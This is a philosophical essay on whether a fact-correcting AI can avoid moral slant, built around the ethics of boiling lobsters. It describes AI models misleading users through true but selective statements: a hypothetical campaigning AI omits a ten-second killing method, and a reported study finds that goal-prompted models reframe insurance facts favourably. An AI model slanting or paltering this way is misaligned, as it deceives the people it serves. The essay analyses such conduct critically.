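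The definition is also too broad. Few readers notice how the order of facts affects them, so even an AI with no aim would have a hidden influence on them and count as manipulative. Radim Belohrad's criterion is hidden intentions instead, so only the campaigning AI would count. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a teenager who nags for a new phone seems manipulative without hiding anything.

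A third account treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if someone dwells too much on what is less relevant to the choice. If the user comes away thinking that every cooked lobster dies slowly, anyone can tell that the belief is false without taking a moral view. But judging whether the user now thinks too much about the lobster's death requires a moral view of how much that death matters compared with the dinner.

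Philosophers who accept the trickery account also disagree about whose norms to apply. If the influencer's own norms count, developers who sincerely believe that suffering is the most important fact about cooking lobster aren't manipulating users by emphasizing it, because they are directing attention where they think it belongs. But a company that sells plant-based seafood and cares nothing for animals is manipulating its users, even if its AI gives an identical answer. If objective norms count, both answers get the same verdict, but reaching it requires knowing how much a lobster's death matters. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account of manipulation but argues that it fails.

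Michael Klenk's account may suit AI best, because it doesn't require an intention to deceive. Klenk sees manipulators as careless, in that they use a method of influence without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the other person. If developers rewarded a model whenever a user decided to skip the lobster, training would favour whatever wording worked, whether or not it worked by giving users a good reason. On Klenk's account, that would be manipulation even if all four facts happened to be good reasons. It would be much better to reward the model when users can answer questions about lobsters correctly afterwards, though someone would still have to decide which questions to ask.

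Most philosophers allow that manipulation is sometimes justified, for instance when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A defender of the campaigning AI might accept the charge of manipulation and argue that it is justified too, and perhaps sparing enough lobsters from boiling water would justify some manipulation. But a fact-correcting AI can't use this defence, because it would have to supply the moral principle behind it, which it has promised not to do.

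### Paltering

Selective truth is most clearly manipulative when it leaves someone with a false belief. Suppose a user asks whether scientists have proved that lobsters feel pain. The AI replies, "Experts reviewed more than 300 studies, and Parliament then recognised lobsters as sentient." Both statements are true, but the user will probably take the reply as a yes. The experts wrote that nobody can prove beyond reasonable doubt that lobsters feel pain.

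*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying, which uses false statements, and from staying silent while someone believes something false.

In the main face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played a landowner negotiating a sale. The land was worth $36 million to $44 million for ordinary housing but over $60 million for commercial development. The buyers were secretly working for the researchers and always planned commercial development. When a student asked about this, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others paltered with remarks such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

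| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

Paltering misled the sellers about as well as lying did, and the small differences were not statistically significant. When the sellers learned of the buyer's real plan, their trust fell by about 1.9 points on a seven-point scale after a palter and 2.2 after a lie.

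People who palter, or mislead others with true statements, judge it as more ethical than their targets do. In one experiment, participants imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start and telling the buyer, truthfully, that it had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before. They rated their own ethics at 3.4 out of 7, while participants who imagined being the buyer gave the seller 2.5. In an online negotiation, 20% of the buyers whom the researchers had told to answer honestly paltered anyway. Developers who test only whether each of an AI's statements is true could make the sellers' mistake of ignoring the impression those statements leave.

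People also thought worse of their own paltering when it answered a direct question than when nobody had asked. That matters for chatbots, which mostly answer questions. But the experiments involved negotiations, where people half expect the other side to hold something back. They can't show whether someone who discovered that an AI assistant had paltered would feel more betrayed than the students did, or would blame the company instead of the assistant.

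One co-author, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* records who collected the data for this paper. Three of her four co-authors say she was involved in collecting data only for a preliminary survey of 184 executives, 52% of whom said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations. The fourth didn't know. If the three are right, the results from the land sale and the used car don't depend on data she collected.

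### Moral misdirection

The campaigning AI could avoid paltering by mentioning the knife in its last line, so that the user ended up with no false beliefs about lobsters, and still devote the rest of its answer to the slow death. Richard Yetter Chappell, who co-wrote the argument about the fruit bowl, offers a broader concept that covers such cases. *Moral Misdirection* defines it as speech that works to distract people from more important moral truths. Such speech predictably lowers the "importance-weighted accuracy" of their moral beliefs, a measure in which important beliefs count for more.

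Chappell gives the example of Don, who shares only the kind of crime stories about immigrants that Gardiner discusses. Don can't defend himself by saying that every story was true, because the false impression the stories leave matters more than the truth of any one of them. A speaker can also be guilty of misdirection through carelessness. But a teacher who simplifies a topic isn't guilty of it, even if the pupils pick up some technically false beliefs, as long as they understand the important things better.

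This test improves on counting true statements, but it needs to weight beliefs by importance. Suppose a user starts out believing that lobsters feel nothing and that a cook can kill one in seconds. After talking to the original version of the campaigning AI, which left out the knife, the user believes that lobsters probably feel pain and that every cooked lobster dies slowly. The first belief is now right, but the second is now wrong. If the belief about pain is three times as important as the belief about killing methods, the user's score rises from 1 out of 4 to 3 out of 4, and the AI passes the test. If the weights are reversed, the score falls from 3 to 1, and the AI is guilty of misdirection.

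Someone who thinks it wrong to eat any animal that can suffer would probably choose the first set of weights, while someone who thinks eating lobster is fine if the animal dies quickly would probably choose the second. They could agree about every fact in the conversation and still disagree about whether the AI had misled the user.

Chappell admits that judgments of importance are contestable but thinks people should make them anyway, because others can object and the debate can move to the real disagreement. That is good advice for a columnist, who is free to say what matters most and defend it, but an AI that only corrects facts would be arguing for a moral view if it followed it.

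Chappell's longest example shows how much depends on the weight given to each fact. In a WIRED article, the philosopher Leif Wenar criticised the charity evaluator GiveWell for not highlighting on its front page the rare harms caused by the charities it recommends. Chappell compares this to demanding a skull and crossbones on vaccine syringes, since the charities do far more good than harm. But people who think harming someone is worse than failing to help could reasonably want to hear about the harms first. Chappell may well be right about GiveWell, but that conclusion would rest on a moral argument about aid rather than a neutral test of accuracy.

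The test works better when people share an aim. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several governments suspended some vaccines because of uncertain, rare side effects. Chappell calls this inadvertent misdirection, because the most important thing for anyone to know was that they would be safer vaccinated. Nearly everyone wanted to avoid serious illness, whether from the virus or the vaccine, so comparing the two risks settled which fact mattered more.

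Misleading emphasis on vaccine risks probably did more damage than false claims. In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined experiments on more than 18,000 people with data on how many Facebook users had seen each of 13,206 links about vaccines. They estimated that sceptical links that fact-checkers had not flagged as false reduced Americans' willingness to get vaccinated 46 times as much in total as flagged misinformation did. Flagged stories did more harm per view, but far fewer people saw them. Some of the most viewed links were news reports about rare deaths after vaccination. An AI that corrected only false statements would have left most of the total effect in place. The study estimated people's intentions and did not count missed vaccinations, but the gap is so large that the conclusion would probably hold even if the estimates were well off.

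### What silence tells a listener

Economists have argued that selective truth shouldn't fool a careful listener. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can't lie, but may be vague. If the seller says, "There are at least six apples," the buyer can reason that a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" to get a higher price, so there must be exactly six. If the seller says nothing, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best by stating the exact number.

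Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of information about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavorable, so he gains nothing by withholding it.

The same reasoning could protect some users from the campaigning AI. Suppose a user knows the LSE team's grading scheme and the AI's purpose, and knows that the AI has the review. If the AI says that the evidence is "at least substantial", the user can work out that the grade was "substantial", because the next grade up, "strong", would have served the campaign better.

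Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, like any reader of a short answer. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no more favourable than the weakest one reported. A user who reasoned this way would not be misled by the four facts about lobsters. They would assume that anything the AI left out supported the campaign no more strongly than the weakest of the four, and might well count against it.

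This protection depends on what the listener knows. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom points out that his own model is extreme, because the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Nobody can verify that statement when a language model makes it.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a user thinks it 50% likely that there is a quick way to kill a lobster, and the AI doesn't mention one. The user knows about the campaign, and reasons that the AI would have announced it if there were no quick way, since that would strengthen the case against eating lobster. If the user is sure that the AI knows the answer, its silence proves that a quick way exists. If the user thinks there is only an even chance that it knows, then it would certainly be silent if a quick way existed, and would be silent half the time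 if none did. The probability that a quick way exists becomes

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3, or about 67%

Now take a user who believes the AI is a neutral adviser. This user expects it to mention a quick way if it knows of one, and not to bother saying that there isn't one. With the same even chance that the AI knows, its silence lowers the probability to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3, or about 33%

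When an AI doesn't mention a quick way to do something, a suspicious user becomes more likely to believe that one exists, while a trusting user becomes less likely to. A trusting user who was sure that the AI knew the answer would conclude that there was no quick way. Selective silence is therefore most misleading when people believe the AI is knowledgeable and neutral, which is how the developers of a fact-correcting AI would want people to see it.

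Both of these users had at least wondered about quicker methods. Someone who had never thought about them would not notice the AI had left them out, and so would infer nothing. A buyer can see the apple box and knows what a label should state, but no user could list everything a language model might have mentioned, because it has learned so much.

The argument also holds only if statements are easy to make and check. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box with a doctor's contribution to research on ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical school to understand. The evidence on lobster pain falls between the two. The listener also has to know which facts count as bad news. Every buyer wants more apples, but a user who learns that families depend on lobster fishing may see it as a reason to keep buying lobster or as irrelevant.

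### The same six facts with and without a goal

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether giving language models a goal changes how they present a fixed set of facts. The study used 160 scenarios written for it, 20 in each of eight areas such as finance, healthcare and law. In each scenario, someone faces a decision, and the model writes a short summary to help them make it. The model receives six unlabelled facts in shuffled order, three for the option under discussion and three against it.

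Each model wrote two summaries of the same facts for each scenario. For one, the researchers simply asked for a summary that used only those facts. For the other, they gave the model a role and an institution's goal, such as helping an insurer enrol more families, but never told it to mislead anyone. They tested 12 configurations of models from the GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families, counting a model separately when it reasoned before answering.

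The summaries left out very few facts. Those written with a goal included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones, compared with 99.3% and 99.6% for those written without one. A fact-checker looking for false statements or missing facts would have found little wrong with most of the summaries.

The order and the wording changed much more. The average shift in order was 0.106. With three favourable and three unfavourable facts, which make nine pairs, this means the favourable fact came first in about one more pair when there was a goal. A language model scored the framing of each fact as 1 if the wording favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. The average score rose by 0.202, which is equivalent to about one fact in five going from neutral to favourable. Framing shifted significantly in all 12 configurations and order in 11.

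In one scenario, a family might have to pay up to $8,900 a year under an insurance plan. Both summaries of the plan included all six facts. The neutral one stated the $8,900 figure and warned that costs could be unpredictable. The one written with a goal called the maximum "just $8,900" and presented the plan's refusal to cover most care outside its network as an "emergency safety net".

The distortion was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and close to zero for most models in law. The researchers suggest that models may respond more cautiously in legal settings. The two GPT models had the lowest average distortion, and DeepSeek v4 with reasoning had the highest. But reasoning had no consistent effect, increasing distortion in one mid-sized Qwen model and reducing it in a larger one.

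Two people compared the summaries in 50 pairs, the 25 with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest, to test whether readers would notice the distortion. They saw all six facts but didn't know which summary had been written with a goal. They picked that summary as giving a better impression than the facts warranted in 56% of their judgments of the high-scoring pairs, compared with 14% for the low-scoring pairs. This is good evidence that the scores track something readers recognise as misleading. But it comes from two readers and from the extremes of the scale, so it doesn't show how often a typical summary would mislead people.

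Giannouris and colleagues also tried a safeguard on two small models. They kept the goal but added an instruction to cover every fact and not to soften or amplify any benefit, cost or risk. The table shows how far each model shifted towards the goal, compared with its neutral summaries. Emphasis means the share of a summary's text that covers favourable facts.

| Measure | Qwen3 8B, goal | Qwen3 8B, goal and safeguard | Llama 3.1 8B, goal | Llama 3.1 8B, goal and safeguard |
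|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | 0.079 | 0.020 | 0.146 | 0.054 |
| Order | 0.092 | −0.027 | 0.085 | 0.043 |
| Framing | 0.185 | 0.065 | 0.234 | 0.087 |

Adding one instruction removed more than 60% of the shift in emphasis and framing in both Llama and Qwen. It halved the shift in order in Llama and slightly reversed it in Qwen. These results are encouraging for such a simple remedy, though larger models might respond differently.

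The benchmark measures how far a goal moves a model from its own neutral summary, so it can't detect a slant that the neutral summary already has. A model that played down animal suffering whatever its instructions were could score zero. The researchers also had to decide which facts favoured each option. That was fairly easy for insurance, where a family wants good cover at a low price. For lobsters, they would first have to decide whether a long tradition of boiling them counts in favour of the practice.

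### Persuading with more facts

An AI with a goal can also persuade people by giving them more facts than they can check. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Telling a model to pack its case with facts and evidence worked best of the strategies tested, and was 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. The more factual claims a model made, the more it tended to change people's minds.

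But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A developer who allowed only true statements would lose some of the models' claims, and the experiments don't show how persuasive the rest would be. A campaigning AI might still have plenty of material after strict fact-checking, because there are many true facts about lobsters and a user can think of only a few replies during a conversation.

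### What developers' rules leave to judgment

Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone. The rule covers false impressions that Claude intentionally creates through technically true statements or selective framings. Claude may still choose what to emphasise and frame things compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead people.

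The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, contain a similar rule. A model must not pursue its own agenda by steering users, for example by concealing relevant facts or selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. The Spec also treats deliberately withholding information as a kind of lie if it would materially change the user's understanding of the truth.

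Both sets of rules would probably prohibit what the campaigning AI did. Someone who asked about cooking lobster would want to know about a method that takes ten seconds, and the AI deliberately left it out to make lobster seem unacceptable. The insurance summary is harder to judge. The goal of enrolling more families was the insurer's, so a rule against a model pursuing its own agenda doesn't obviously apply. A rule against misleading people applies if "just $8,900" misleads them, but a family with a high income might find "just" fair.

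The rules also depend heavily on intention. Anthropic's rule concerns impressions that Claude creates intentionally, and OpenAI's concerns deliberate withholding and the pursuit of an agenda. Neither wording clearly covers a slant that a model picked up from its training data without anyone choosing it. Developers could drop the requirement of intention and forbid every misleading emphasis, whatever its cause. A model would then have to judge how much attention each fact deserved, which it couldn't determine from words like "relevant" and "materially".

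Even a model that is allowed to be compassionate has to choose which facts to add. Suppose a cook who has boiled lobsters alive for thirty years asks how long they take to die. The model could say that it can take several minutes, then add that few cooks knew this when they trained. Or it could add that the animal probably feels pain for some of that time. Both additions could be true, and both could come from compassion, the first for the cook and the second for the lobster.

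## Would presenting all the facts remove the choice?

An AI choosing between a fact that comforts the cook and one that draws attention to the lobster could give both. It could even give every fact that might bear on live boiling, from the structure of a lobster's nerves to the price of a stunner. Nobody could then accuse it of picking facts to suit a moral view.

No real AI could present all the facts, but philosophers have argued for decades about what would happen if someone could. Their interest came from full-information accounts, which hold that what is good for a person is what they would want if fully informed. These theories start from the observation that people often want things that won't benefit them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible.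 If she knew, she would presumably want something else, and on these theories that informed desire determines what is good for her.

Full-information accounts concern what benefits a person, not what is right or wrong. But both these accounts and the idea of a fact-correcting AI reflect the hope that facts can improve people's attitudes without anyone adding values.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

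The philosopher Richard Brandt described such a process in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) and called it "cognitive psychotherapy", though it isn't a treatment therapists offer. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person confronts a desire by repeatedly bringing relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt counts the desire as rational if it would survive this and irrational otherwise. He proposed that philosophers replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire, and built a moral theory on that basis.

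In a later paper in *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels, 1998), Brandt lists ways a preference can be defective. One is generalising from an abnormal case. Someone who once got food poisoning from a spoiled lobster may dislike all shellfish for years. If they kept vividly reminding themselves that most lobsters aren't spoiled, the dislike might fade.

Brandt considered the process value-free. It relies only on reflection and excludes the influence of prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Sennett explains that Brandt thought each of these could let in other people's values. The developers of a fact-correcting AI might exclude similar influences.

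Brandt also had a way to decide which facts are relevant. On Piper's reading in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a fact is relevant if it affects what the person wants or decides, so nobody needs a moral principle to sort the facts. The lobster's pain is relevant to any cook it would move, but the colour of the pot is not, because thinking about it changes nothing.

But a fact can change what someone wants without giving them a good reason to change. A diner who vividly pictures the half-digested food in a lobster's stomach may lose all desire to eat the lobster, but that doesn't show that the meal would have been bad for them.

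The opposite problem is a desire that no fact can change. Sennett points out that someone who eats compulsively, fully aware of the danger, has a rational desire on Brandt's definition if reflection doesn't weaken it. Brandt accepted this, writing that some desires learned firmly in childhood may resist everything, and that these "qualify as rational". The moral equivalent would be a person whose contempt for the poor survives every correction, as Forst feared it might, and is therefore rational by Brandt's test.

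Piper thinks Brandt must either count any desire that survives exposure to the facts as rational, whatever the reason it survives, or say that a desire survives because the person independently recognises that it is rational. The second option would exclude the contempt, but it requires a standard of rationality beyond the effects that facts happen to have on people.

### Railton's informed adviser

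If full information changed someone a great deal, the desires it gave them might not suit their actual life. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a person whose fully informed self has tasted many fine wines and now wants expensive bottles. The actual person can't taste the difference, so buying those bottles would waste their money.

The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, what is good for someone is what their fully and vividly informed self would want them to want, given their actual situation. An adviser who prefers fine wine could therefore still recommend a cheap bottle to the person they are advising.

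Shemmer objects that the adviser needs some standard for turning its own tastes into advice, and that the theory doesn't supply one. The adviser can't just recommend whatever would be good for the actual person, because the theory is supposed to define what that is. Making the adviser benevolent raises the same problem, since being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone. Full information doesn't guarantee kindness either, since an informed self might despise its ignorant counterpart and want it to suffer.

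In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati raised a different objection, that people may not care what this adviser wants. In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) explains that to grasp how much someone's bluntness hurts their friends, the adviser must be able to empathise with those friends. A person without empathy may not care about the adviser's wishes. Norlin compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

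Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that people's ideals are part of what motivates them. Someone who lacks empathy but wishes they had more could have a reason to listen to an empathetic adviser. That seems right, but it doesn't help with someone who has no such wish. Rosati's objection also challenges the hope that full information is neutral. If people have to acquire new feelings to understand some of the facts, then giving them those facts also changes the character they bring to judging them.

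### One fact, many presentations

Brandt wanted people to represent facts in an ideally vivid way. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that there are many ways to represent the same fact, and they can move people differently. For example, a lobster can take several minutes to die in boiling water. A cook could read that sentence, watch a film of the death, study a chart of the animal's nerve activity, or imagine being in the pot. After seeing the film, the cook might never boil a lobster again, while the chart might have no effect.

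Velleman's objection can be set out in four steps:

1. On a full-information account, what is good for someone depends on what they would want after taking in all the facts.
2. They can only take in a fact through some representation of it.
3. Different representations of the same fact can produce different desires.
4. So the facts alone don't determine what they would want, and the account gives no definite answer until someone chooses the representations.

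Accuracy can't determine the choice between representations that are all accurate. Vividness can't either, because a film of a fishing family losing its income could be as vivid as the film of the lobster. Someone would still have to decide how long each film should be and which to show last.

Don Loeb's *Full-information theories of individual good* (1995) also raised the problem of how the facts are presented. According to Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this debate on the forum LessWrong, Loeb also worried that learning enough could take lifetimes and that a person's verdict could keep changing as information came in. A theorist could avoid the wait by counting only what the science of the day has established, but then what is good for someone would depend implausibly on when they lived.

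### Comparing whole lives

Some choices are between whole ways of living, such as staying in a fishing village or leaving for a city. To compare them, the informed adviser has to know what each would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that no adviser could know this in the way the theory requires. Gwern's outline of the argument goes through the ways in which the adviser might learn:

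- By description. The adviser learns about each life without living it. But some experiences may contain information that a person can get only by having them.
- By living the lives in turn and remembering them. The memories would change the later lives. Someone who had already spent forty years in a city couldn't experience the village as a person does who has never wondered about anywhere else.
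- By living the lives in turn and forgetting each one before the next. Each life could then be as it would have been, but the adviser's judgments at different times might conflict, and the theory would need some way to combine them.

The order of the lives matters most if the adviser remembers them. The village, for example, might seem duller after the city than before it. Ten lives can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and the theory gives no rule for choosing the correct one.

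Rosati argued that even an adviser with perfect knowledge of every life might be unable to compare them. Norlin explains this with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but fully appreciating either of these lives requires a certain kind of character. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no settled personality, and therefore no basis for preferring either.

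Norlin doubts that Rosati proved such an adviser impossible, and thinks she may have shown only that one is hard to imagine. Gwern makes a stronger criticism of Sobel, whose argument seems to require an adviser who never errs. No moral theory could meet that standard, since anyone applying a theory can be wrong about the facts. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Gwern discusses, suggests that the adviser compare lives two at a time and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise.

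These replies make the adviser more plausible, but its verdict can still depend on how it learned what it knows. A fallible adviser could rank the village above the city after having its experiences in one order, and below it after having them in another, without making a mistake either time.

### Four replies and their costs

A defender of full-information accounts could specify more exactly how the facts should be presented. Sobel (2009) compares this to testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers could cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry each time, and vary the order, all without knowing which flavour ought to win.

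Sobel was answering David Enoch, who had asked why anyone who thinks desires make things good should prefer informed desires to actual ones. In Enoch's example, it makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Sobel replies that information has another purpose, to show the person what an option would really be like.

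That is a good answer for ice cream, because a tester can offer a spoonful. It is much harder to apply to whole lives, because it requires the kind of experience that Sobel himself had argued in 1994 nobody could have. It also covers only what an option is like to experience. A person choosing between jobs may care how many people each would help, and that number can still be presented in many ways.

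Another reply is to average over presentations, so that no single one decides the result. The cost is that someone must choose which presentations to include and how much each should count. Suppose there are ten honest presentations of live boiling, seven written and three filmed. A cook would rate the case for a ban at 35 out of 100 after any of the written ones and at 75 after any of the films. (These numbers are invented.) If each presentation counts equally, the average is

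(7 × 35 + 3 × 75) / 10 = 47

If writing and film count equally, it is

(35 + 75) / 2 = 55

A cook who supports a ban whenever the rating is above 50 would oppose it on the first calculation and support it on the second, and no fact about lobsters is a reason to prefer one calculation to the other.

The defender could instead accept a range of informed verdicts. A commenter on Gwern's summary proposes that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others another, the two lives are incomparable. This still rules out a lot, since hardly any informed version of the woman in Sobel's example would recommend marrying the sweetheart. But the theory then gives no guidance on the hard choices, where people most want help. How many choices are hard also depends on which presentations of the facts count. For example, including one very powerful film could make a settled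 question look open.

The most recent reply, Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025), rejects as untenable the version of these theories that requires complete information. It defends a weaker version, based on the preferences people can form from accurate information and considered judgment. How much information they need can vary with the person and the choice. This avoids the impossible adviser, and Norlin had thought Rosati might accept a similar view, based on what a person is capable of knowing.

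Critics doubt that anyone can say what counts as informed without making a value judgment. Fumagalli cites McQuillin and Sugden, who call even the concept of complete information "inescapably normative". He answers that information comes in degrees, so a standard that varies isn't a problem in itself. That may be enough for a theory of welfare, but an AI would again have to decide how many facts a cook needs and which ones, and giving all the facts was meant to avoid that decision.

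### From a person's good to moral views

Some of these objections matter least when a user's argument rests on a single false premise, such as that lobsters feel no pain. Good evidence of pain undermines the argument whether it comes as a sentence or a film, because the user only needs to believe the fact, not picture it vividly.

Velleman's objection applies when people weigh several considerations without a rule, as most do when they think about live boiling as a whole. Since framing effects on moral judgment are modest on average, many people would probably reach the same verdict after any honest presentation of the facts. But the presentation could determine the verdict for people whose considerations are closely balanced.

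The argument about comparing lives is less of a problem for many moral questions, because a person can judge that a punishment was unjust without having lived as the prisoner. But morality adds a difficulty that Railton's adviser doesn't face, since that adviser compares only the possible lives of one person. Sobel's rule is that information should show what an option is really like, but for live boiling, someone still has to decide whose experiences to present. Showing the cook what boiling is like for the lobster, if it is like anything, treats the lobster's experience as something that counts.

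In theory, variation between presentations is less of a problem for moral questions than for questions about what is good for a person. On a full-information account, informed desires make something good for a person, so if those desires vary with the presentation, what is good for that person is indefinite. Many people think that moral truths, by contrast, don't depend on anyone's attitudes. On their view, if one film turns a viewer against boiling and another makes the same viewer accept it, one of the films has misled the viewer. But an AI could tell which one only if it already knew whether boiling was wrong.

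### A reader with limited time

Philosophers can imagine advisers with unlimited time and memory, but an AI's users have limits on both. When Brandt discussed how people should choose between actions, he conceded that there is "an inability to get everything adequately, or even equally, before the mind" (quoted in Piper). He advised people to do their best and accepted that they would fall short of ideal rationality.

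Piper replies that such failures don't count as failures on Brandt's view. If a fact is relevant only when it affects someone's decision, then a fact they had in front of them but barely noticed was irrelevant. Suppose an AI gives a cook a thousand facts about lobsters, and the evidence that lobsters feel pain is number 700. By then the cook has stopped concentrating, and carries on boiling them. On Piper's reading of Brandt, the evidence wasn't relevant to the cook's decision, though most people would say the cook missed it.

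Even a narrow question has too many facts for anyone to take in. The LSE team drew on more than 300 studies of sentience. If each is about 8,000 words long, the total is 2.4 million words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. The reader would still have to learn about the cost of stunners and the incomes of fishing families.

So a complete answer would have to be something like an archive, and each user would read only a small part of it. Two cooks with access to the same archive might search it differently, one for "how to kill a lobster humanely" and the other for "keeping lobster meat fresh". If each reads the first ten results, they will learn different facts and may well reach different views about boiling lobsters, even though the AI has withheld nothing from either of them.

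Leaving nothing out therefore moves the choice of facts from the speaker to whatever directs the reader's attention, including the order of the archive, the ranking of the search results, and the reader's interests and patience. Developers design the order and the ranking, so they still make part of the choice. They may make more of it than before, because few readers would suspect a source that hides nothing. If a reader gives up and asks an AI which ten facts matter most, the AI again makes the whole choice.

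When readers' own interests partly determine which facts they read, they stay in charge, but those interests also determine which of their mistakes they find. A supporter of sterilization in 1927 with a complete archive would probably have looked up what it cost to run the institutions. He might never have read about what the operation meant to women like Carrie Buck, even if the archive held a full account.

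## Do these choices bring the circularity back?

Even if an archive holds every fact, someone has to choose which ones to use, and moral values can guide that choice. Fact correction looked promising because it seemed to keep an AI's second-hand morality out of the argument. If that morality helps choose the facts, the circularity problem may return.

The argument that it does return runs:

1. To correct someone's factual beliefs, an AI must choose which facts to raise, how much evidence to require, how to word each fact and what to emphasise.
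2. Some of these choices need moral judgments.
3. The AI learned its moral judgments from people.
4. So some of its corrections depend on people's morality.
5. People's morality is what the corrections are supposed to improve.
6. So the AI can't improve people's morality independently.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 holds even if developers give the AI fixed rules, such as "correct only stated errors", because the developers have then made the choice themselves.

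A defender of the AI can challenge the word "need" in premise 2. If the evidence doesn't settle which of two facts to mention, the AI could pick one at random. Betz made this point about scientists, who can roll a die without obviously relying on any particular moral assumption. Magnus replied that someone who flips a coin between two restaurants still has a practical reason, such as not wanting to spend long deciding. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, finds that the dispute depends on what "value-laden" means. No moral value has to motivate the result of a die roll. But whoever rolls the die gives up justifying that result, and the result can still affect things people care about.

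An AI that rolled a die and told a cook about a lobster's price instead of its pain couldn't give the cook a reason for that choice. Premise 2 is therefore best read as the claim that some choices can't be justified without moral judgments. Ward reads the argument from inductive risk the same way. This claim is weaker than saying that the AI can't choose without values, but it is strong enough here because developers would want to be able to defend what their AI tells people.

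Premise 3 is broadly true, but the "people" it mentions vary widely. A language model learns from vegans and fishing families, and from writers of 1927 and of today. This variety weakens the step from 5 to 6. An AI that warns a cook about a spoiled lobster relies on the view that illness is bad, which nobody is trying to improve. It could rely on that view while helping to correct another part of human morality. Similarly, checking a thermometer against two others from the same factory will reveal a fault in one of them, but not a fault that the factory built into all three.

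So the conclusion follows only where the value behind a choice is mistaken in a way that hides the mistake. Suppose most people care too little about lobsters, and an AI has learned to do the same. It will demand stronger evidence before it contradicts anyone about lobster pain, and will mention pain later and more briefly than price. Its users will go on believing that lobsters feel nothing, which is one of the beliefs that let them care so little.

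### Three kinds of dependence

A correction can depend on values in at least three ways, and they do different amounts of damage.

- **A value can merely cause a choice.** In one of Ward's examples, Keira wants to save money, so she shows her son Randall only the ten cheapest dogs at a shelter, and he picks the cutest. Her frugality influenced his choice without being one of his reasons. An AI may mention price before pain because the people who wrote its training text cared more about price, though nobody told it to.
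- **A choice can need a value to justify it.** Developers might tell an AI to mention that a cook can kill a lobster with a knife in ten seconds. Asked why it should mention this rather than the price of butter, they would have to say that avoidable suffering matters.
- **The stated fact can contain a value.** "Live boiling is inhumane" makes a claim about what happens to the lobster and also judges it.

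Reasoning is viciously circular when its conclusion is among its own grounds. A value that merely causes a choice doesn't make the reasoning circular. A biologist may study lobsters because she loves them, and her experiments could still produce evidence that they don't feel pain. Values that influence choices in this way can make an AI one-sided, and developers may not notice because nobody chose the slant. But that is a problem of unreliability, not circular reasoning.

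Using a value to justify choosing a fact doesn't make the case for that fact circular either. The evidence that lobsters feel pain doesn't include the claim that suffering matters. The reasoning becomes circular if someone uses the result of the choice to support the value. Suppose developers who think live boiling is wrong build an AI that mentions the lobster's pain first. Most users come to agree with them, and the developers cite this agreement as independent evidence that boiling is wrong. But the developers arranged the facts this way because of their own view, and that helped produce the agreement, so it adds little support. It wouldn't be circular for them to claim only that their users now know more about lobsters.

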